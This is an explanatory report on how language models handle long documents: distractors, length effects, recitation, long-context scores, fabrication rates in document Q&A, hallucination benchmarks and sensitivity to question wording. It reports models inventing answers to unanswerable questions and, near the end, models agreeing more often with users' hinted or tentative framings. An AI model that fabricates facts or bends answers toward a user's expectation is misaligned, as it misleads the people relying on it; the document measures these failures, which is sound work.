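A distractor is text that resembles the evidence but doesn't answer the question. In one of Chroma's tests, the question was what the best writing advice the author got from a college classmate was, and the planted answer was to write every week. The distractors included advice from a college professor and advice from a high school classmate. One distractor lowered accuracy and four lowered it further, and the effects were larger in longer inputs. GPT models gave confident wrong answers most often and Claude models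 least often. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 tended to respond that they could find no answer.

The softmax formula shows why a few distractors can matter so much. In the example with 1,000 irrelevant tokens, adding four distractor tokens with a score of 7 cuts the relevant token's weight from 75% to 36%. It would take almost 4,400 more irrelevant tokens to cause the same drop.

Many tests make an input longer by adding distractors, so it is hard to tell whether the length or the distractors caused a drop in accuracy. Gollapudi and colleagues tested Gemini-3-flash, a commercial model, on finding the right document for web queries. It named the right document 95.0% of the time among 500 documents and 16.2% among 10,000. A conventional search model, which scores each document separately and so has no shared attention to dilute, also fell from 95.5% to 20.2%. The 10,000-document collection contained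 up to 24 near misses for each query, most of which were missing from the 500-document collection. Much of Gemini's decline may therefore reflect a harder search.

Evidence is also harder to find if it shares no words with the question. In Chroma's example from the NoLiMa benchmark, the question is which character has been to Helsinki, and the evidence is that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, so the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. Accuracy on NoLiMa drops considerably as inputs get longer, but 72.4% of its questions need such outside knowledge, so the benchmark tests that knowledge as well as the ability to find evidence without matching words.

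Chroma tried to isolate the effect of wording by writing, for each of two questions, eight answers that resembled the question to different degrees. It measured the resemblance with five programs. In short inputs, the better models did well even when the answer looked little like the question. As the input grew, accuracy on those answers fell faster than on the close matches. Each question and answer stayed the same while the irrelevant text grew, so the difficulty of the pair can't explain the fall. A manager who asks what Harrow "would owe" could have this problem if Schedule 4 uses only the phrase "sums due on determination", where "determination" is a lawyer's word for the end of an agreement.

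### Length without distraction

A model might also find all the evidence and still give a worse answer because the input is long. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They split short problems into evidence and a question, then put up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the two. The evidence came first, where models should find it most easily.

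Du and colleagues used four tasks. One, VarSum, listed the values of 50 variables and asked for the sum of three. The others were school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) and short programming problems (HumanEval), all from standard benchmarks. They ran the fullest tests on two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. To check that these models could find the evidence, the researchers separately asked them to copy out the evidence and the question, and counted only exact copies as correct.

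Llama copied 97% of the MMLU problems exactly, both in their short form and with 30,000 tokens of filler, but its accuracy on them fell from 63.2% to 39.0% with the filler.

Du and colleagues first used essays by the investor Paul Graham as filler. They then replaced the essays with whitespace, which carries almost no information. Finally, they masked the filler so that the models could attend only to the evidence and the question, which were 30,000 positions apart. The table gives the change in accuracy at 30,000 tokens, in percentage points. The short-input scores come from the essay runs and differed by up to about six points in the other runs.

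| Model and task | Short input | Essays | Whitespace | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, VarSum | 96.0% | −85.0 | −48.0 | −50.0 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 87.8% | −12.3 | −7.0 | −19.6 |
| Llama, MMLU | 63.2% | −24.2 | −20.2 | −21.1 |
| Llama, HumanEval | 57.3% | −47.6 | −31.7 | −50.0 |
| Mistral, VarSum | 68.0% | −66.0 | −28.0 | −34.0 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 70.6% | −34.2 | −30.0 | −15.1 |
| Mistral, MMLU | 54.1% | −20.3 | −14.0 | −11.8 |
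| Mistral, HumanEval | 34.8% | −34.8 | −11.0 | −7.9 |

Du and colleagues summarise the losses, in percentage points, as 13.9% to 85%. Both ends of the range match results from the essay runs on the two small models, but the range leaves out Llama's smaller losses on school mathematics, of 5.4 to 12.3 points. The copying scores weren't always perfect. Llama's fell by 17 points on VarSum at 30,000 tokens, so failing to find the evidence could explain some of the 85-point loss there, but not most of it.

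In a further test, the researchers put the whitespace at the start, so that the evidence came directly before the question. At 30,000 tokens the two models still lost between 7 and 20 points. Masking removes the competition for attention but keeps the distance between evidence and question, while leading whitespace does the reverse. Accuracy fell in both cases, so "length alone" probably covers at least two effects. Dilution can't explain the losses under masking, which Du and colleagues link to a positional bias that models acquire in training.

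They also tested three hosted models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0, but only with whitespace. These mostly held up much better. GPT-4o and Gemini made no errors on VarSum at any length. On school mathematics, GPT-4o lost between 7 and 8.5 points, whereas Gemini gained between 6 and 9. The one very large loss was Claude's 67.6 points on MMLU, which is far out of line with the other results. Claude's figures also need some caution because its VarSum and HumanEval rows are identical, which looks like a copying error.

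The experiment makes a convincing case that two small models lose accuracy as the input gets longer, even after they have found the evidence. The case is weaker for the hosted models. Du and colleagues ran every experiment only once and did not test whether the hosted models could copy the evidence, partly because those models sometimes refused to recite it.

### Reciting the evidence first

If length itself does harm, shortening the input should help. Du and colleagues asked the model to copy out the relevant text, then gave it a new prompt that contained only the copied text and the question.

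This method raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%, a gain of 31.2 points, on school math problems with about 26,000 tokens of essays added as filler. A few of those points are unrelated to length, since the method also raised accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2% when there was no filler to remove.

GPT-4o gained less from recitation. Du and colleagues tested it on two question-answering tasks from RULER, a long-context benchmark, with inputs of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. On the harder task, recitation added 2 to 4 points at every length, with the largest gain at 32,000 tokens. On the easier task, it added up to 2.6 points at short lengths and nothing at 128,000 tokens.

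The remedy works only if the first step finds the right text. For Harrow, the manager would ask the model to copy every provision about leaving early or paying on exit, then ask the question again in a new conversation with only those provisions. If the first step misses Schedule 4, the second cannot find the fee, and the shorter prompt may make the incomplete answer look better supported than it is. The small open-weight models had this problem on RULER, where they did worse than when answering directly because they failed to find the documents. Recitation does let the manager compare the copied clauses with the contract.

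### Where current models stand

Developers now mostly report long-context ability with MRCR v2, a test in which a long conversation contains several similar requests and the model must retrieve the response to a particular one. The hardest common version has eight such requests. The similar requests act as distractors, so the test is considerably harder than finding one out-of-place sentence in a long text.

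The scores have risen quickly. *Claude Opus 4.6 targets research workflows with 1M-token context window* (Buntz, 2026) collects the figures that Anthropic and Google published for their models up to February. The figures for the two newer OpenAI models come from OpenAI's September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Model | Length of input (tokens) | MRCR v2 score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 million | 18.5% |
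| Gemini 3 Pro | 128,000 | 77% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 million | 26.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 million | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 256,000–512,000 | 91.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 512,000–1 million | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 256,000–512,000 | 100.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 512,000–1 million | 96.3% |

A year earlier, models with million-token windows could make little reliable use of that length on this test. GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that language models do not inevitably lose much of their accuracy as inputs grow longer. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that OpenAI may have overcome one of the field's persistent challenges, and he could well be right about this kind of retrieval.

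However, all of these scores come from the developers. OpenAI reports its best result from any level of reasoning effort and lists no competitors' scores for this test. Scores can also vary for unclear reasons. An article posted on SoylentNews in May, about a start-up selling a long-context model, gives Claude Opus 4.7 a score of 32.2%, compared with the 76% that Anthropic reported for the previous version. Either the newer model was much worse at this task or the test conditions were different.

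An independent leaderboard can settle such questions by testing every model the same way. HELM Long Context does this with five tasks, including MRCR, two question-answering tasks from RULER and a summarisation task. But leaderboards are hard to keep current because new models come out so often. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released within ten days of one another. GPT-6 Astra had been OpenAI's best model for barely two months when the company's new flagship came out.

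Some newer tests are closer to office work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* cites a legal benchmark in which a model must find the relevant facts across source documents, apply them to a detailed brief and produce a finished piece of work. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as Claude Fable 5.2. Such a large difference between two of the best models suggests that this work is far from routine for them, whatever their retrieval scores, though the ratio alone doesn't show how often either model fails.

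### Why finding one sentence is not enough

The most common long-context test, needle in a haystack, checks whether a model can retrieve one sentence placed in a long document. In the original version, the sentence shares words with the question and has little to do with the surrounding text. The test therefore doesn't show how well a model handles distractors or wording that differs from the question, and it requires no reasoning once the model has found the sentence.

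A model can do almost perfectly on needle tests and still search badly. MSA-4B, a model built for very long inputs, had near-perfect needle scores according to its developers. In tests by Gollapudi and colleagues, the share of web queries for which it named the right document fell from 93.8% among 500 documents to 16.0% among 10,000. As with Gemini, some of that decline comes from the added near misses, but real collections of contracts or medical records also contain many near misses.

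Most practical questions also depend on more than one passage. If a model finds each fact 95% of the time, and its misses are independent, it will find all of ten facts only about 60% of the time. Harrow's manager needs only two facts, but he does not know that, and he would not learn from a correct quotation of clause 14 that Schedule 4 exists.

Chroma's most realistic test used 306 questions about earlier chats between a user and an assistant. Each model answered once from the full history, which averaged about 113,000 tokens, and once from only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did markedly better with the short version. Extra reasoning improved both scores but did not close the gap. Claude models showed the widest gap, largely because they abstained. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history lacked the dates of a gardening workshop and a tomato planting, although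 it included both. Such a reply counts as an extraction error even though it invents no date.

The organization of the surrounding text also affects how well a model finds a planted sentence. In Chroma's tests, all 18 models did better when the surrounding sentences were shuffled than when they formed coherent essays. Chroma had expected the opposite and has no firm explanation. A model's score on a needle test with one kind of document may therefore not predict its score with another kind, even at the same length.

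A needle test also cannot show whether a model has noticed what a document lacks. To tell the manager that nothing else in the contract affects the bill, a model has to consider every clause, because no single sentence contains the answer. AbsenceBench comes closer to this task by testing whether models recognise that a piece of text is missing. Chroma notes that performance on AbsenceBench also declines as inputs get longer.

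## How often models invent facts about long documents

When someone asks about something a document doesn't mention, the model should say so. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, measured how often 35 open-weight models invented an answer instead. The models worked from document collections of about 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens, and the experiment used 172 billion tokens. At the shortest length, the best model invented answers to 1.19% of such questions, and the median model to about a quarter.

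### Documents built from a database

Researchers usually build this kind of test by collecting real documents and having people, or another model, write the correct answers. Those answers can be wrong, and the documents may be in the tested model's training data. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) introduces RIKER, a method that creates the facts first and then generates documents from them. A program fills a database with invented people, companies, properties and contracts. It then turns the records into leases, sales agents' field reports and staff evaluations, using templates rather than a language model to produce the text. The templates vary the tone, section order and standard wording.

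The program draws names for all three kinds of document from shared lists, so an agent who closed a lease can also appear in a field report and in her evaluation. In the first RIKER study, the 32,000-token collection had 110 documents and the 200,000-token collection had 637.

The facts exist before the documents do, so the database also serves as the answer key, and software can mark the replies by fixed rules. Some questions ask for a fact from one document, such as the monthly rent in a lease. Others need several documents, for example to count one landlord's leases. The rest, called probes, have no answer in the collection.

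Some probes ask about a person or company that appears nowhere. The program takes these names from the unused part of its lists, so they look as plausible as the real ones. Other probes ask for a detail that a document leaves out, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no clause on pets. The correct replies are "unknown" and "not applicable", or equivalent wording. The fabrication rate is the share of probes that a model gets wrong.

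Any specific answer about a person who doesn't exist is an invention. Answers about missing details are harder to classify. For example, someone could reasonably say that the pet deposit in such a lease is zero, and whether that counts as a fabrication depends on the marking rules. The published rate combines both kinds of probe.

### Fabrication at three lengths

Roig ran each model eight times at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. The table gives each model's lowest rate across all temperatures and hardware. GLM models come from the Chinese company Z.ai and Qwen models from Alibaba. The medians are calculated from the individual models' figures.

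| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.27% | 10.42% | 46.73% |
| Median of all models tested at that length | 25.8% | 30.1% | 41.0% |
| Median of the 11 models tested at every length | 23.3% | 22.1% | 41.0% |

The study's conclusion that fabrication rises steeply with length holds for the longest inputs, but the evidence for a steep rise up to 128,000 tokens is thin. The typical model's rate rose by about four percentage points between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and 7 of the 26 models tested at both lengths fabricated less at 128,000. Roig discusses three of the seven, all poor performers that also got worse at extracting facts. But GLM 4.7, another of the seven, had the seventh-best overall accuracy at 128,000 tokens.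 Among the 11 models tested at every length, the median rate barely changed up to 128,000 tokens, then nearly doubled beyond that.

GLM 4.6 nominally accepts 200,000 tokens, but its overall accuracy fell from 93% at 32,000 tokens to 38% at 200,000. The drop is unlikely to be a fluke, because the model's fabrication rate at 200,000 tokens was 78.6% in the first RIKER study. General causes such as attention dilution can't explain on their own why GLM 4.6 got so much worse while Qwen3 Next barely changed.

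No model stayed below 10% at 200,000 tokens, but only 11 models were tested at that length, and a better model might well have done so. GLM 4.5, the best model at both shorter lengths, could not be tested because its context window is too small. MiniMax M2 and DeepSeek V3.1, which had rates of just over 7% at 128,000 tokens, were not tested either.

Accuracy fell faster on questions that draw on several documents. Qwen3 Coder 480B answered 93% of them correctly at 32,000 tokens but 61% at 200,000, where it still extracted single facts correctly 82% of the time. Roig doesn't count these errors as hallucinations, since they may come from a missed document or bad arithmetic.

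### Models that read well and still invent

Llama 3.1 70B, from Meta, extracted 90% of the facts that were in the documents at 32,000 tokens and fabricated answers to 53% of the probes. GLM 4.5 Air extracted 91% and fabricated on 6%. A test that asks only about facts in the documents would rate these two models as nearly equal. (These figures are for the temperature at which each model had its best overall accuracy. At its best temperature for fabrication, Llama still fabricated on 49.5% of the probes.)

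Model size explains little of the difference in fabrication rates. The Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had rates of 40%, 50% and 27%, all far above those of the GLM 4.5 models. Roig infers that resistance to fabrication comes from training. That seems likely, because common grading schemes strongly reward guessing, but Roig didn't examine how the models were trained.

Across the 35 models, the correlation between extraction accuracy and fabrication rate is about −0.7, so models that extracted facts more accurately usually fabricated less. This is stronger than the weak correlation Roig describes. All seven models with fabrication rates below 10% extracted more than 90% of the facts. Most of the exceptions extracted well but still fabricated often, so a high extraction score is a poor guarantee of low fabrication. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, extracted 97% of the facts,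 as many as the best models, but fabricated on 29% of the probes. A low extraction score is a fairly reliable sign that a model fabricates often.

### Temperature zero

Roig argues that developers should not always set the temperature to zero for factual work, though many do. A temperature above zero gave the lowest fabrication rate in 48 of 90 combinations of model, length and hardware (53%).

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because zero was compared with three other settings. If temperature made no difference, zero would be best about a quarter of the time, but it was best in 47% of cases. The published table doesn't separate the three higher settings, but zero may well have been the best single choice for someone who could not test each model first. The choice rarely mattered much, since overall accuracy seldom differed by more than three points between a model's best and worst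 temperature.

A better argument against temperature zero for very long inputs is that a model that has begun to repeat itself may never stop, because it has no chance of choosing a less likely token. Roig found that for Llama 3.1 8B at 128,000 tokens, 14% of answers ran until they hit the maximum length at temperature zero, compared with 2% at temperature one. For GLM 4.7 at 200,000 tokens, the figures were 2.6% and 0.05%.

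A higher temperature can also lower accuracy. When Roig raised GLM 4.6's temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 at 200,000 tokens in the first study, the number of runaway answers fell from 184 to 4, but overall accuracy fell from 37% to 27%. A runaway answer is easier to notice than an invented rent figure because it looks broken.

### The same models measured three times

More than 99% of the 172 billion tokens are input, mostly the same collections read again for each question, so the total makes the results look more precise than they are. The published percentages for 32,000 tokens are consistent with a set of 126 probes, each asked eight times. If so, GLM 4.5's rate of 1.19% would be 12 fabrications in 1,008 answers.

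This rate is also slightly too low, because choosing the lowest result across several temperatures and machines favours runs that did well by chance. At temperature zero, GLM 4.5 fabricated on 1.6% of probes on Nvidia hardware and 1.9% on AMD hardware. The difference hardly matters for this model, but the selection affects every model in the ranking.

The first RIKER study gives a better idea of the uncertainty. Its main run had 110 questions at 32,000 tokens, about 11 of them probes, and used a temperature of 0.4. Roig then retested ten models with four sets of 150 probes. (The paper gives the length for this retest as 128,000 tokens in the text but 32,000 in a table. The number of tokens used fits 32,000.) The table below compares fabrication rates for six of the models.

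| Model | First study, about 11 probes | First study, 600 probes | Larger study, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| GLM 4.6 | 10.2% | 9.7% | 7.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 20.5% | 17.3% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3 Next | 40.9% | 19.9% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 6.8% | 18.4% | 12.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39.8% | 38.8% | 49.5% |

Qwen3 Next's results are the hardest to explain. In the main run of the first study, its rate was 40.9% at 32,000 tokens, 9.6% at 128,000 and 15.2% at 200,000, which would mean it invented far less when it had more to read. Roig attributes this to the small number of probes at the shortest length. That is surely part of the explanation, because the test at that length had only 11 distinct questions, each asked eight times. But the retest used 600 probes and still found a rate of 19.9%, nearly three times the 7.0% in the larger study.

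The choice of temperature probably can't account for a gap of that size, but the software that runs the models might. In the larger study, DeepSeek V3.1 fabricated on 14.4% of the probes on AMD machines and 6.4% on Nvidia machines at the same temperature. Roig suspects that the AMD machines had a version of this software about two months older, and concludes that hardware itself makes no meaningful difference. If Roig is right, a model's fabrication rate depends partly on the software version, and a company running the same model may get a different rate from the published one.

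GLM 4.5 had the lowest rate in all three runs, and Llama 3.1 70B was always among the worst. The figures support at most a rough grouping of the models in between.

Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, which sells AI systems to businesses and has an interest in showing that models need careful selection and safeguards. Signal65, a testing firm, provided the computing power. Nobody has yet replicated the results with another method. Roig also discloses that generative AI drafted most of the text and made the tables, and that people reviewed both. They missed some errors. For example, according to the text, 17 of the 35 models fabricated on more than 25% of probes at 32,000 tokens, but the table lists 20. Roig has promised to publish the raw outputs, which would let others check the other results.

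The invented documents are also tidier than real ones. They are all in English, with no scanning errors and no contradictions between sources. The questions also come with instructions on format, such as to reply with only a number, which might push a model to give a number where none exists.

### From a probe rate to an error rate

The fabrication rate applies only to questions that the documents can't answer. The share of all answers that are fabricated is this rate multiplied by the share of questions that have no answer in the documents. If 10% of users' questions have no answer there and the model fabricates on 25% of those, 2.5% of all its answers are fabrications.

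With the same mix of questions, GLM 4.5 at 128,000 tokens would fabricate about 0.3% of its answers and GLM 4.6 at 200,000 tokens about 7%. The mix is usually unknown and depends on who is asking. Harrow's lawyer, who drafted the contract, will seldom ask about a clause that isn't there, but the manager, who has never read it, could easily ask what discount Harrow gets for paying early when the contract offers none.

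Models also make errors on questions that the documents do answer. At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 405B fabricated answers to 26.5% of probes for absent facts and correctly extracted 95.1% of the facts that were present. If one question in ten had no answer, about 2.7% of its replies would be fabrications, and another 4.4% would misreport or miss facts in the documents. Most of its errors would therefore be extraction errors, even though it fabricates this often.

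### What developers and leaderboards count

Roig didn't test any hosted models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Developers and independent testers publish hallucination figures for those models, and some are very low, but the figures measure different things.

The most widely reported independent figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The original set, described in the paper *AA-Omniscience*, has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The model gets no documents or web search, so the test measures what it can recall and whether it declines to answer when it can't. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals.

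AA-Omniscience calculates a model's hallucination rate using only the questions it fails to answer correctly. Suppose a model gets 1,000 questions, answers 700 correctly and 60 wrongly, and declines the other 240. Its hallucination rate is 60 out of 300, or 20%, but only 6% of its responses are false, or about 8% of the answers it attempts. Headlines tend to leave out this distinction. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported a hallucination rate of 91% for a Google model that it also described as the most accurate. Both can be true because the rate excludes correct answers.

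A model can also get a very low rate by answering very few questions. In early September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion weights, had the lowest rate on the test, at 1%. Artificial Analysis therefore also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. When the test launched in November 2025, only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

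The best models have improved a great deal since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) gives Google's Gemini 4 Carbon a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, even though the new version dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. These figures imply that Carbon answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, and left most of the rest unanswered. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, but was not among the top three for net score, so it can't have answered much more than half of the questions correctly. Which model is better depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

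According to AIgazine, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 (the test report a developer publishes with a model) covers errors on thousands of prompts written to resemble real use of ChatGPT. An AI grader that could search the web checked the answers. GPT-5.2 has since been replaced several times, but the figures show how much the unit of measurement matters.

| Model | Claims that were incorrect | Answers with at least one major error |
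|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

A newer version isn't always better, since GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on both counts.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists several kinds of error that Anthropic reports separately, including wrong answers to factual questions, acceptance of false premises, and "input hallucinations", in which the model invents the contents of a missing input. Input hallucinations are the closest of these to the errors RIKER probes for, but they involve inventing a whole missing document rather than one detail of a document that is there. The model responded honestly to 80% of the questions with false premises. On a test in 12 languages, built from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language, it gave incorrect answers 12.1% of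 the time, the lowest rate of the models compared. Because these tests measure different errors, a model that fails on 20% of false-premise questions isn't necessarily worse than one with a published error rate of 6% on another test.

Two other well-known tests give the model a document. In Google's FACTS Grounding, the model writes a long answer based on a supplied text, and other language models judge whether the text supports it. Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, has models summarise documents and uses a trained classifier to find summaries with unsupported statements. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers both Vectara's leaderboard and AA-Omniscience under factuality and truthfulness, but the two can easily rank the same models differently. A model that knows a great deal may add true background to a summary, which Vectara's test counts as an error, while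 the same knowledge raises the model's score on AA-Omniscience.

| Test | What the model receives | What counts as an error | What the rate is a share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIKER probes | Documents and a question they can't answer | Any specific answer | Unanswerable questions |
| AA-Omniscience | A factual question | A wrong answer | Responses that were not correct |
| OpenAI's conversation test | A typical ChatGPT prompt | A false claim | All claims, or all answers |
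| FACTS Grounding | A document and a request | An answer the document doesn't fully support | All answers |
| Vectara's leaderboard | A document to summarise | A summary with an unsupported statement | Summaries written |

These rates can't be converted into one another without knowing how often each model abstains, how many claims it makes per answer and how hard the questions are. The rates also depend on how the researchers mark the answers. RIKER uses a fixed key, while the document tests from Google and Vectara use models to judge other models, so some of the counted errors will be the judge's mistakes.

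Comparing models on the same test is safer than comparing results from different tests. Anthropic describes hallucination in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. That claim compares two models on the company's own tests, so it gives no reason to prefer Sonnet 5 to another developer's model.

Some newer tests fail a model's work for hallucination. Artificial Analysis runs a version of a legal benchmark by Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. This version has 120 private tasks, such as writing memos from case documents. Artificial Analysis now checks each piece of work against the source documents and gives no credit if it contains a material hallucination, even if it meets all the other criteria. The score doesn't show how often a model hallucinates, though, because work can also fail for other reasons.

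### Errors in long answers

RIKER's probes and the questions in AA-Omniscience call for short replies, but people also ask for summaries of whole contracts or case files, and longer answers leave more room for error. If 0.8% of a model's claims are false and the errors are independent, an answer with seven claims has about a 5% chance of including at least one false claim. For a summary with 100 claims, the chance is 55%. Real errors tend to cluster, which would lower the second figure, but a model with a low error rate per claim can still often make a mistake somewhere in a long summary.

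In summaries of long documents, hallucinations tend to cluster towards the end. A reader who finds the first few paragraphs accurate will therefore be too confident about the rest. If a summary followed the order of Harrow's contract, its last few lines would cover Schedule 4 and the fee for leaving early.

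## How the wording of a question changes the answer

Most tests ask a model each question in one wording, but people ask the same question in many ways. A model computes the probabilities for its next token from every token in the input, so any rewording changes those probabilities at least slightly. The answer usually stays the same, and is most likely to change when two candidate answers had similar probabilities under the original wording.

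Suppose Harrow's manager asks, "How much notice must we give?" and the model gives "90" a score of 5.0 and "30" a score of 4.8. Leaving other tokens aside, "90" has a probability of about 55%. If he asks "What's our notice period?" instead, the scores might be 4.8 and 5.0, which would give "30" the 55% probability. At temperature zero, the model always picks the token with the highest score, so this small shift changes its answer from the correct "90" to the incorrect "30".

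Developers can't simply remove this dependence on wording, because it also lets users steer a model with instructions, including instructions not to invent facts. They want a model that responds to changes in a prompt's meaning and ignores changes that affect only its wording.

### Format, paraphrase and framing

Format changes alter how the text looks, such as by adding line breaks or quotation marks, or by labelling answer options with numbers instead of letters. Typing errors also count as format changes, but they can do more damage because the software that splits text into tokens may break a misspelled word into unfamiliar pieces.

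Paraphrasing a question can change a model's answer even though the meaning stays the same. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) gives the example of a model that finds no pneumothorax when asked about one by that name, but finds one when the question calls it a collapsed lung, which is the everyday term for the same condition.

Framing hints at the answer the user expects, as in "This treatment works, right?" A considerate reply might reflect that expectation in its tone, but the facts should stay the same.

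### Measuring sensitivity

The table shows invented answers to one question in five wordings. The contract requires 90 days.

| Wording | Change from the original | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| "How much notice must we give?" | None | 90 days |
| "how much notise must we give" | Format | 90 days |
| "What's our notice period?" | Paraphrase | 30 days |
| "How long before leaving must we tell the owner?" | Paraphrase | 90 days |
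| "We only need to give 30 days' notice, right?" | Framing | 90 days |

The model's average accuracy is 80%. Its flip rate, the share of rewordings that change the original answer, is 25%. Some researchers instead count the share of questions with at least one flip, which here is 100%. Worst-case accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right in every wording, is zero.

Accuracy spread is the difference between a model's accuracy with its best wording and with its worst, though some researchers report the standard deviation across wordings instead. For a single question the spread can only be 0 or 100 points, so it needs a larger test, and even then it can mislead. Suppose a test asks five questions in five wordings each, and the model gets each question wrong in exactly one wording, a different one for each question. Its accuracy is 80% in every wording, so the spread is zero, even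 though it doesn't get any question right in all five wordings.

Worst-case accuracy tends to fall as researchers test more wordings of a question, because the model may answer correctly under one wording and incorrectly under another. This makes worst-case figures hard to compare between studies that use different numbers of wordings.

### How much of the effect comes from scoring

Studies from 2023 and 2024 made prompt sensitivity look severe. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) recounts a finding by Melanie Sclar and colleagues that changing only the capitalization, spacing or separators in a prompt could significantly affect performance. Voronov and colleagues found that no format worked best for every model. In an example from *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025), relabelling the answer options from letters to numbers reversed the ranking of four open-weight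 models on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

Hua and colleagues suspected that the scoring was partly to blame. Many earlier studies compared the probabilities of the answer options or searched the reply for an expected string. A model that gave the right answer in an unexpected form could be marked wrong, and some prompts produce unexpected forms more often than others. The team tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. They scored the answers in the usual way and also had another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge whether each answer matched the correct one.

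For Gemma-2, a small Google model, accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% under the usual scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. Using the judge cut the standard deviation to half a point and raised the average correlation between rankings of the four open-weight models under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92. The two methods gave similar results on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, where the usual scoring already recognises equivalent expressions. Together, these results are good evidence that scoring caused much of the spread in earlier work.

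Individual answers were less steady than these averages suggest. People also marked answers to 50 questions from each benchmark in all 12 wordings. Only 73% of the questions were marked the same way in every wording. The figure ranged from 88% on SimpleQA to 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. The models got the other 27% right in some wordings and wrong in others, though Hua and colleagues call this variation minimal. Chance can explain little of it, because the models always picked the most likely token. The changes largely cancelled out in the averages, as in the five-question example.

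A model acting as a judge can also be sensitive to wording. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a newer Mistral model gave most items the same mark. Paraphrasing its marking instructions raised the standard deviation of its scores from 0.31–0.35 to 0.45–0.55, while its predecessor's changed little, from 0.94 to 0.87. Checking an answer against a known correct one is easier than awarding marks, and Hua and colleagues got nearly identical results on ARC-Challenge from two different judges.

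### Whether newer models are steadier

Romanou and colleagues made several kinds of changes to six multiple-choice benchmarks and tested commercial and open-weight models. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell with the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over the benchmarks. Word-level changes include typing errors and missing words. Padding means stray characters around the prompt, and added context includes personas and emotional phrases.

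| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The two commercial models handled stray characters far better than Llama 3.1 8B did, but they handled word-level changes about as badly as it did. The figures overstate the typical loss because each comes from the worst change in its group. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, and developers have since replaced both commercial models. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that the small losses from paraphrasing may make the models look more robust than they are, because GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have turned awkward questions into standard prose.

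Step-by-step reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy overall, but under the most harmful word-level changes it reduced the average loss only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar problem in the older GPT-4o. Reasoning raised that model's accuracy on 100 school mathematics problems from 42% to 90%, but simulated typing errors lowered it to 70%.

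Romanou and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in a model's right and wrong answers came from wording. If a model answers a question correctly in a fraction q of its wordings, the variance for that question is q(1 − q), which is zero when the model is always right or always wrong and highest when it is right half the time. They averaged this over all questions and divided by the total variance. The result was about half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. Each model answered only once per wording, so these shares may include some chance variation.

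Newer models still respond to hints, but differently. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about 20 personal choices with no correct answer, such as what to name a cat. The models had to reply yes or no. On average they agreed with 48% of neutral questions ("Is Luna the better choice?"), 41% of confident ones ("Luna is the better choice, right?") and 68% of tentative ones that ended in "maybe?"

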